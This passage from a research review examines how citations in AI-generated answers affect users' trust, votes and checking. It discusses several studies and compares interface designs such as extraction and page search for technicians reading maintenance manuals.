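After GPT-4 had written an answer, a program entered it into Google and attached the top results as citations, so even the valid citations had no influence on what GPT-4 wrote. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the program instead attached web addresses from other people's questions. Every citation appeared as a number, and participants could see the address only by moving the mouse over it.

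| Citations | Average trust | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Both groups with citations gave significantly higher ratings than the group without, but five citations raised ratings no more than one did. The increase was about 0.4 points, less than 5 percent of the scale's range.

A further analysis separated valid from random citations and adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

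The paper's only direct test of random citations against none does not support the abstract's stronger claim that citations increased trust, "a result that held true even when the citations were random". The test covers answers whose citations participants had checked by moving the mouse over them. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

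This test addresses a different question from the abstract's because it excludes participants who did not check the citations. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77 percent). They may have checked the answers they already doubted, so the lower ratings do not show that checking reduced their trust.

The experiment's design supports the abstract's claim better than its statistics do. When participants did not check an answer's citations, random and valid ones looked the same, so both should have affected trust in that answer equally.

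This also makes the 0.27-point gap between random and valid citations hard to explain. If participants checked a tenth of the random citations and rated those answers about 0.6 points lower than other cited answers, the group's average would fall by only 0.06. Lasting suspicion does not seem to account for the rest, because ratings of later answers did not fall significantly after someone checked a random citation.

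Part of the gap may be a chance difference between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones. The published analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. That makes differences between groups look more certain than they are.

### Links, invalid links and highlighted doubt

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the population's. Each participant read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Each answer had the same wording for everyone, but links and other features varied between groups.

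Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The researchers reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

| Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Adding links | +0.091 |
| Making one of the links invalid | −0.021, not significant |
| Highlighting uncertain statements | −0.157 |
| Explaining how AI search works | −0.011, not significant |
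| Reporting that few users found such answers helpful, rather than many | −0.213 |

The effect of links is 1.5 percent of the scale's range. The main analysis overstates the evidence for this effect (p < 0.001) because it treats each person's nine ratings as independent. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled people's group assignments, a difference this large arose by chance about 3 percent of the time. Invented figures for other users' approval had more than twice the effect of links.

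Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. In their test, three of seven answers had a single bad link, chosen at random for each participant. Depending on the question, the link was either broken or led to an irrelevant page. The result shows that people did not react to one bad link in an answer, but it is weak evidence about answers with only bad links. The margin of error also allows for a drop in trust of up to about 0.05 points, more than half of the increase from adding links.

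Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw and clicked more there, but those whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust it significantly less.

Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation was wrong from the start, because it included raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. One of its links was to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The researchers left this question out of the comparison of valid and invalid links, but it was one of three topics on which adding links significantly increased trust. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a citation made a false claim more believable.

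The effect of links was not significant on the other six topics, but links may still have had an effect there. Each topic had only about 1,600 ratings from the two groups compared, so even if links raised trust by 0.09 points on every topic, we would expect only about three of the nine results to be significant. A separate test did find some real variation between topics.

#### What highlighting did

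The highlighting group saw coloured text instead of links. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. The researchers applied the colours themselves, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that other web pages disputed.

According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but no version of the answers used green alone. Participants saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange, and they trusted the orange-only answers 0.338 points less. If each version made up about half of the answers, the overall effect of −0.157 implies that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and that the two colours together had almost no effect. Li and Aral write that both versions lowered trust, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

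Lower trust is a sensible response to a warning that other sources disagree. If an assistant marks a torque value as uncertain, the mechanic should be less willing to use it. But the experiment did not compare correct and incorrect highlighted answers, so it cannot show whether highlighting helps people tell them apart. A company that judged designs by user trust alone might add links and remove the warnings.

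The study also recorded clicks and reading time. People who trusted an answer more clicked slightly more and moved on slightly sooner, but trust explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in either. Neither measure shows whether anyone would have acted on the answer.

### Votes for irrelevant citations

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from people asking their own questions. Visitors to a website typed a question, received answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in 2025, the site recorded more than 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes.

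The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each AI model from its wins and losses. They added features of the answers, such as length or number of citations. In a simplified form with one feature,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two AI models, d is the difference between their answers on that feature, rescaled so that features are comparable, and β is the weight voters seem to give the feature. If the AI models are equally strong and d is 1, a β of 0.29 means that answer A wins 57 percent of the votes, compared with 50 percent if β were zero.

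The weight was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations. To find out whether it mattered if citations supported the claims, the researchers used a language model to split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and label each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

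Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence voters. The results fit that explanation, but they are only correlations. Each irrelevant citation was attached to a claim, so an answer with more of them usually contained more claims, and voters may have liked the additional content. Some of the pages labelled irrelevant were related to the subject, but the claims citing them went slightly beyond their content. Labelling errors would also make the two kinds of citation look more alike than they were.

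The number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect for "guidance", a category that covers instructions and troubleshooting, such as how to replace a laptop battery. Questions about a maintenance manual are closest to this category. The researchers did not report separate results for supporting and irrelevant citations on guidance questions, so voters may still have failed to distinguish them.

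Another analysis of the same votes suggests that people pay little attention to who is being cited. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited at least one news outlet. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets significantly predicted the vote. The number of citations significantly predicted the vote in the full dataset but not in these comparisons. This may be because the sample was smaller, or because additional citations matter less when both answers already have some.

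### Researchers who penalised bad citations

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for questions about scientific research and got a different result. Both AI models received the same question and passages from papers. The initial voters were 102 graduate students, each with at least two published papers and an hour of training. The researchers also standardised the answers' format so that layout would not sway the votes.

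A language model labelled the citations in 3,000 of the 20,832 votes. The table compares the weights with those from the general public.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15, with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Included in the row above |

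If the two scales are comparable, one more unit of bad citations would lower an answer's share of the researchers' votes from 50 to about 46 percent, while one more unit of irrelevant citations would raise its share of the public's votes from 50 to about 57 percent. However, Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the negative weight they found might come mainly from contradictions.

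#### More sources, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with the Shannon index:

D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. If an answer about the pump cites the torque table four times, D is 0. If it cites the table twice and the lubrication note twice, D is 1. Doubling both leaves D at 1 but raises the citation count from four to eight.

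A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In the pump example, the researchers would therefore tend to prefer four citations to eight. This may not conflict with the small positive weight for citation count in the original analysis, because Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, so a higher count mostly meant citing the same sources again.

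The same pattern appeared in 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, judged by annotators with PhD-level training. Greater diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points, and a higher count lowered it by 6.5. Mismatches, such as a citation number with no entry in the reference list, lowered it by 10.1 points.

These results suggest that experts do not simply reward answers for having more citations. They do not independently confirm that experts notice unsupported claims. Nearly all the votes came from SciArena, and neither diversity nor count measures whether the citations support the claims. A reader can also spot a missing reference without opening any source.

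### Why the results differ

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. Someone who knows a field may recognise a cited paper from its authors and date and see that it could not support the claim. Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree and among people who did not work in technology. But these are broad measures of background, and no study compared how experts and non-experts in the subject responded to the same answers.

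Access to sources cannot be enough by itself to make readers react to bad citations. Hou and colleagues say that annotators in both of their datasets could consult the cited papers, but participants in Li and Aral's experiment could also click on the links and showed no significant reaction to bad ones. A citation's appearance may also matter. SciArena showed authors and years in the text, while Ding and colleagues showed only a number until the reader hovered over it.

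Stakes might affect how carefully people read, but these studies provide little evidence of it. The voters in Search Arena asked their own questions and presumably wanted good answers, yet they did not rate answers lower for irrelevant citations. None of the studies had consequences for participants who chose wrongly.

The methods may also explain some of the difference. In Search Arena, each AI model ran its own web search, so citations may have signaled a more thorough answer. In SciArena, both AI models worked from the same passages, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the citations. The two studies also used different language models to label support, and only SciArena combined irrelevant with contradicting citations.

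Comparisons with the trust experiments are harder still, because people there rate a single answer, while voters see two and can tell which cites better sources. Expertise probably explains part of the contrast, but the studies differ in too many ways to estimate how much. A clearer test would show technicians and non-technicians the same pairs of answers, with the answers in each pair differing only in the passages they cite.

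### How votes can train a model to add citations

Preferences matter beyond these studies because companies use them to train language models. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the language model to write answers that receive a high reward. The reward model learns by minimising

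loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r is the reward for an answer. The loss falls as the reward model gives the chosen answer a higher reward than the rejected one.

Suppose answers A and B both give 60 N·m for the mounting bolts and cite the torque table, but B also cites the removal procedure. If voters choose B 57 percent of the time, the average loss is lowest when B's reward is higher by ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28. Training then encourages the language model to add irrelevant citations. If voters choose B 46 percent of the time, as the SciArena weight would suggest, B's reward is lower by 0.16 and training discourages irrelevant citations.

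The same thing could happen with a wrong answer. A voter who does not know the correct torque cannot tell that 72 N·m is wrong and may still reward the citation beside it. None of these researchers trained a model on the votes to see how its citations changed, so the size of this effect is unknown. Real training also uses other signals, which could offset the effect.

#### Language models as voters

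Companies often replace human voters with language models, which are cheaper. Hou and colleagues tested four models as judges. On the SciArena votes, all four preferred diverse citations more strongly than the human experts did. On ResearchQA, only two had a significant preference for them, and it was weaker than the experts'. Three of the four favoured longer answers on both datasets. The models could not open the cited sources, so their judgments had to be based on the text of the answers and what the models had learned in training.

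In one experiment, the researchers altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. A reward based on such judges might therefore teach a model to write references that look right even if the links lead to the wrong source.

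Language models are also imperfect substitutes for expert judges in general. Zhao and colleagues had several models predict which of two scientific answers a researcher had chosen. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models may do better.

If a company collects preference data by having mechanics rate answers with a thumbs up or down before they check the manual, the ratings will partly reflect how convincing the answers look. Hou and colleagues recommend clear criteria for judging citations, along with tools that make the cited content easier to understand. The company could also have graders judge separately whether each cited passage supports its claim, and reward a citation only when it does.

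### How far this applies to technicians

None of these studies tested maintenance technicians, used a manual, or measured whether people acted on a wrong answer because it had a citation. The results are only indirect evidence about technicians, and they conflict on whether citations make unsupported claims more believable.

Citations could be more persuasive in maintenance than on the web. Technicians must follow an approved manual, and most of those Chaparro and colleagues surveyed rarely or never found errors in its text. A citation to "Pump manual, section 6.3, current revision" could therefore make an answer seem authoritative even if the section does not support it. Schedule pressure might also lead technicians to accept a plausible value.

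Technicians know their equipment, however, and an experienced mechanic might find 72 N·m suspicious for those bolts or realise that a removal procedure is unlikely to give a tightening torque. The first SciArena voters included 42 engineering students, some of them in mechanical and aviation engineering. Experts like these seem less easily swayed by irrelevant citations than the public, but the SciArena voters were judging answers to research questions and were not repairing a machine.

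Experience helps less when a mistake looks reasonable, as when the assistant takes 45 N·m for pump 1620 from the wrong row of the right table. The public voters in Search Arena did not significantly penalise contradictions like this, and SciArena did not report them separately. Neither study shows whether even experts would notice the wrong row.

A company could test this safely with a simulated job. Technicians would read answers to torque questions, some right and some wrong, and write down the value they would set. Each wrong value would appear to some technicians without a citation, to others with an irrelevant one, and to others with a citation to the right table. The effect of a citation on reliance is then

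effect = P(uses the wrong value | citation) − P(uses the wrong value | no citation)

The test also needs correct answers, because otherwise a technician who rejects everything would seem careful. If technicians used the wrong value 50 percent of the time without a citation and 60 percent with one, the test would need roughly 390 responses in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Forty technicians could provide these by each answering about ten questions per condition, but the test would need more people if some technicians were much more trusting than others.

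## Verification: whether readers check, and designs that show them the source

An answer is checkable if a reader could confirm or reject it by reading the cited source, whether or not anyone does. Suppose the assistant tells the mechanic with pump 1620 and dry threads that the mounting bolts take 45 N·m, and links to the torque table. The correct value, 60 N·m, is one row further down, so the error is easy to find, but only if the mechanic follows the link.

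### How often people open the sources

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The students read answers to general questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judged their accuracy. They received no instructions about the references. The researchers recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on a reference.

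The rates at which users hovered over and clicked references stayed below 25 percent on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

Asking the students to judge accuracy should have encouraged them to check, which makes the low rates more striking. But there were only 12 students, nothing depended on their answers, and they may have already known why leaves change colour. Participants in Ding and colleagues' trust experiment checked citations at a similar rate, on about a tenth of the answers.

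People who ignore citations may still check in other ways. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot. The answers were wrong half of the time. Participants could use any other source, and a button opened a web search for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most participants either opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on all six questions (82 people) or never opened one (63 people). People were less likely to check if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to check if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether people checked.

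Only about 1 percent of the non-AI pages that people visited came from links in the chatbot's answers. Most of those who checked an answer looked elsewhere, so a low click rate on citations doesn't prove that nobody is checking. A mechanic, similarly, might ignore the assistant's link and look up the torque in the official viewer.

Opening more of these pages did not significantly improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were also common in search results. The superseded pump manual could mislead a mechanic in the same way, because it gives the same 50 N·m as the assistant.

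Checking was more common in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), an experiment on medical questions. Participants who saw ordinary AI answers reported using the links in them for about half of the questions. Both the subject and the interface may have made them more careful. The interface displayed the links and a search panel prominently and asked after every question which sources they had used.

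The 192 participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported that they often verified answers that mattered to them professionally or personally and usually accepted the rest. Some people resent having to check at all. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote that checking "seems to defeat the purpose of AI."

None of these studies measured how often technicians open a cited manual page. A wrong torque value has more serious consequences than a wrong trivia answer, and technicians have a legal duty to follow approved data. However, Ha and colleagues note that technicians do not always read the manual fully. A link to the exact table saves them from searching for it, but they still have to read it.

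### Full documents, passages and explanations

Once someone decides to check an answer, what the screen shows affects how well they do it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, tested this with 162 members of the US public. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it recommended, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

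The researchers divided the participants into three equal groups. One group had the full article as a PDF, and another had the three paragraphs BM25 ranked most relevant to the answer. The third had a language model's explanation of the answer and could not see the article.

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
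| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but this conceals a large difference in over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong answers. Irons and colleagues report that the explanation group was significantly worse at detecting errors. They do not give the rates in their text, but the other results allow an estimate. If 30 percent of the answers are wrong, R is the share of answers accepted and A is the share of correct judgments, then

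share of wrong answers accepted = (R − A + 0.3) / 0.6

The explanation group accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers, calculated as (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6. Its overall accuracy was still high because most answers were right and the group accepted nearly all of them. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would have scored 70 percent.

The group with three paragraphs caught the most errors and was faster than the group with the full article. It also rejected more correct answers, about 16 percent by the same kind of estimate, compared with 9 percent for the full-article group. A mechanic who rejects a correct torque value spends a few minutes looking it up, which is usually better than accepting a wrong one and overtightening the bolts.

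The explanations were unusually persuasive by design, because the researchers' prompt told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Participants, however, read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations from a model asked to assess the answer might have done less harm, but a company that asks a model to explain its own citations could easily get explanations as persuasive as the ones in the study.

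The type of answer also mattered. For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also more accurate than those with three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This suggests showing a short passage when the answer is a single torque value and the whole section when it is a removal procedure.

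Even a single torque value can depend on a condition stated elsewhere in the manual. Suppose a mechanic asks about lubricated threads and the assistant answers "60 N·m". A search for passages that match this answer will find the torque table but may miss the note on lubrication, so the mechanic sees 60 in the table and accepts it. The search should therefore use the question as well as the answer, so that the word "lubricated" can retrieve the note.

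Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who did not open the supporting material, so their results describe only people who check. The overall protection depends on both steps. If readers open the source for a share c of the answers and notice a share d of the errors when they do, then

share of errors caught = c × d

With the full article, readers caught about 74 percent of errors (d ≈ 0.74). At ChatGPT's click rate of 0.12, they would catch only 9 percent. If they opened the source half of the time, they would catch 37 percent. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different people and tasks, and the formula assumes that readers check right and wrong answers equally often. It suggests that getting more readers to look at the source could matter more than improving what they find there. An obvious way to do this is to display the passage beside the answer,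 so that nobody has to click.

### Telling readers how well an answer is supported

Another approach is to tell readers about an answer's weaknesses. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to 30 questions and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair was better by design, because it used relevant passages or covered more of the subject. The workers then saw the same pair with one of three kinds of explanation and chose again.

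- Source explanations listed the supporting passages, or stated that the answer had no traceable origin.
- Grounding explanations linked each statement to a passage, or stated that readers could not reliably check the claims.
- Coverage explanations stated whether the answer covered several aspects of the topic, and named what it might have missed.

Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 69 cases, 27 with grounding explanations, 23 with source explanations and 19 with coverage explanations. Each kind of explanation came with different questions, so these counts are not a fair ranking.

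The explanations were always truthful and explicitly stated what was wrong with the worse answer, yet workers failed to choose the better answer in 45 percent of comparisons. Their comments show that some preferred a clearer or more practical answer. Six workers provided 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results largely reflect a few people's habits. The study measured trust rather than reliance, and did not record how long people took or whether they could tell true claims from false ones.

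For a manual, the coverage explanation is the most interesting, because a missing condition is a common cause of wrong answers. A message such as "This answer does not consider thread lubrication" could prompt the mechanic to look for the note. But the system can write that message only if it has detected the gap, in which case it could also search again or refuse to answer.

#### Showing uncertainty

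Villavicencio and colleagues tested a third kind of help, showing how uncertain the model was. They recruited 192 US adults, nearly all with a degree and none with a medical job, and asked each of them eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answered four of them incorrectly. Participants could follow the AI's links or search the web before deciding.

A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded according to the model's uncertainty about each one.

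| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0 percent of the time compared with 67.4 percent. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy hardly changed.

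The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. The paper describes these as yes-or-no measures for each question, but they are probably average counts, because one interval for link clicks extends beyond 100 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. A badge reading "95 percent supported" beside a torque value could plausibly reduce checking too.

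The uncertainty scores came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers deliberately left them uncalibrated, so a high score did not reliably mean a right answer. Better scores might have helped more. The questions were also hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Checking a torque value against a table is much easier, provided the reader has the right table and any notes that apply.

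*PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that matches claims in answers about research papers with their evidence. The interface lowered people's trust in the language model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it, possibly because they had little time to edit their work. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged a model's reasoning correctly 85.6 percent of the time when they could explore it as a graph, compared with 73.5 percent when they read it as ordinary text. They were also slightly faster with the graph, taking 58 seconds rather than 65.

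That test was about errors in reasoning, not about whether a source supports a claim, but the design could still help readers check calculated values. The assistant could show 60 linked to the table, 20 percent linked to the note, and the multiplication that combines them, instead of a paragraph ending in "48 N·m".

### Returning the manual's exact words

Extractive systems answer with an exact span of the source text, so the model cannot reword the manual. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) developed one for aircraft maintenance, where they consider any invented text unacceptable.

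The system retrieves five passages in the usual way, and a program numbers every word in them. The language model then writes only three values, which identify a passage and the first and last words of the answer. Ordinary code copies the text from the first word through the last. For example, when asked what a light aircraft is for, the model should choose words 149 to 153 of a passage, and the code returns "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

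The numbering is necessary because language models are bad at counting words. Signé and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to locate a given phrase in the passages. It selected exactly the right words 3 percent of the time without numbers and 59 percent with them. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved from 6 to 76 percent, so even with numbers it missed the exact span about a quarter of the time.

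The researchers then tested the whole system on 100 questions about the maintenance manual of a small leisure aircraft. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the questions, and people checked them. With ordinary Llama, extraction reduced the word overlap with the reference answers from 0.48 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the DeepSeek version, the overlap was slightly higher with extraction, but the difference was not significant.

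Extraction raised a score for consistency with the retrieved text from 0.84 to 0.94 for ordinary Llama and from 0.79 to 0.93 for the DeepSeek version. A separate language-model judge gave less clear results, scoring extraction slightly below ordinary RAG for both models when the retrieved passages were certain to contain the answer. Text copied from a passage should agree with that passage, so extraction scores below 1 partly reflect errors in the measures. The judge also wrongly marked correct answers to one question as unsupported in three of six configurations.

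The strongest argument for extraction, regardless of these scores, is that a program can confirm that the returned words are in the manual. The system cannot answer "72 N·m" unless a retrieved passage contains that value, so the mechanic does not have to wonder whether the model misquoted the page.

An exact quotation can still give the wrong value for the job. For pump 1620 with lubricated threads, an extractive system might return "60 N·m" from the right row of the current table, but this is 25 percent higher than the correct 48 N·m. No single quotation could give the right torque, because the number 48 appears nowhere in the manual. Signé and colleagues want future versions to combine several extracts, which could give the mechanic both the table row and the lubrication note needed to calculate the torque.

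The system could also select the wrong words. In the extracted text of the torque table, 45, 20 and 60 are only a few words apart, so a small error in the word numbers could return the torque for older pumps or for the cover bolts. Because the result would still be an exact quotation from the right table, the system should show the quotation highlighted in the printed table.

Extraction also needs a way to refuse when the passages don't contain the answer, which Signé and colleagues leave for future work.

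### Taking the technician to the page

A retrieval-only system, such as Jo's aircraft task search, finds the right part of the manual for the technician to read. It doesn't write an answer or quote any values.

The system indexes task titles and headings, which change less often than the procedures, so a new revision requires little reindexing. The language model that reorders the results receives no torque values, so it cannot misstate them. If its output is unusable, the system keeps the original order.

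A separate model transcribes the pages so that technicians can preview a task before opening it in the official viewer. On Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 manuals, about 2 percent of the transcribed characters were wrong. Even at that low rate, a single wrong digit can change a torque value, so the preview cannot replace the certified page.

With reranking, the right task was among the first five results for about 91 percent of the machine-written queries. A model with 4 billion parameters did almost as well on this measure as one with 70 billion, so an airline could run the system on modest hardware.

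The ten licensed technicians who tried the system worked for a Korean airline and had one to ten years of experience. Each rephrased ten official task titles in everyday language and searched for them in English and Korean. In 197 searches, the right task was among the first ten results 96 percent of the time in English and 86 percent in Korean. The manual was only in English, and several participants said the Korean phrasing felt less natural. Searches took an average of 14 seconds in English and 22 in Korean.

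Workplace shorthand caused some of the failures. One technician looking for "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal" typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove", where L2 is a door position. Another search left out the words "feed line shroud", which distinguished one fuel drain from others. Other failures involved tasks with nearly identical titles, because the system did not index the text that would have distinguished them.

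Jo's reported reduction in lookup time of more than 95 percent, from an estimated 6.35 minutes for experienced technicians to 18 seconds, leaves out what happens after a failed search. The right task was missing from the results in 18 of the 197 searches. If the technician then spent the usual 6.35 minutes, or 381 seconds, the average would be

18 + (18/197) × 381 ≈ 53 seconds

That is still a reduction of about 86 percent. The tests used a mock viewer and lacked the time pressure of real maintenance, so actual savings could differ.

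The measured time also ended when the technician confirmed the right task, so it didn't include any work with the task's contents. A mechanic who reaches section 6.3 of the pump manual in 18 seconds still has to choose the row for pump 1620, notice the lubrication note and calculate 48 N·m. If the note were in a chapter of general instructions, a search of task titles would probably not lead the mechanic to it. The system also does not yet use the aircraft's configuration, so it cannot tell which of several similar tasks applies.

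With this design, technicians must open the source because the system gives them no answer to accept without it. But it cannot ensure that they read the whole procedure. The engineer who adjusted the elevator cables before the 2003 Charlotte crash was using the right procedure but skipped some of its steps.

### The designs compared on the pump

For the mechanic with pump 1620 and lubricated threads, the designs leave different work to do.

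| Design | Typical result | What the mechanic has to do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer with citations | "48 N·m", citing the table and the note | Open both sources, then check the row and the arithmetic | A wrong value or calculation with a convincing citation |
| Exact quotation | "60 N·m" from the current table | Realise that lubrication matters and find the note | The right words without their condition, or words from the wrong row |
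| Page search | A link to section 6.3 | Find the row and the note, then calculate | The wrong task, or a note that the mechanic overlooks |

A free-form answer takes the least effort to use if the reader doesn't check it. A mechanic who does check it still has to read the table and the note in the manual, which removes much of that advantage. When the rules require technicians to work from the certified page anyway, a generated answer saves little time over a good page search.

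The advantage of a free-form answer is coverage. It can combine a table in one chapter with a note in another, and the mechanic can see from the citations that the note exists. A mechanic with only a link to the table might never look for the note. A page search covers anything printed on the page, including diagrams that an extractive system could not quote, but the mechanic has to recognise what matters. Extraction covers the least because the answer must already exist as a continuous piece of text.

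The errors also differ in how easily software can catch them. A program can check that a quotation appears in the current revision, but not that it is complete. Checking a free-form answer requires judging whether the source supports it, which automatic judges often get wrong. In a page search, the system's mistakes tend to be easy to see, since a technician looking for a brake valve will usually notice a page about a fuel drain. A technician's mistakes in reading the right page are harder to see, and the software has no record of them.

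A company can combine these designs. For the pump, the screen could quote the table row, with its headings, and the lubrication note exactly, and ordinary code could calculate 60 × 0.8 = 48 N·m. A link would open section 6.3 in the official viewer. The mechanic would see the evidence without clicking, and the model could not invent any of the numbers. It could still select the wrong row or miss another condition, so the mechanic would still need the link. Irons and colleagues' results give some support for showing passages rather than explanations, but nobody appears to have tested this combination on technicians.

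The best design also depends on the question. For a removal procedure, opening the certified task is probably safest, because any summary could drop a step or a warning. For a single value, a quotation that includes the conditions under which the value applies is quick to read. Free-form answers are most useful when the evidence is in several places and the mechanic would not know where to look.

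A company can use the system's logs to measure how often technicians open the cited pages for each kind of question. Technicians may open a page without reading it, so this rate is an upper limit on how often they check answers through the assistant's own links. If they rarely open the source for torque questions, the company could display the table and its notes instead of the torque value alone.
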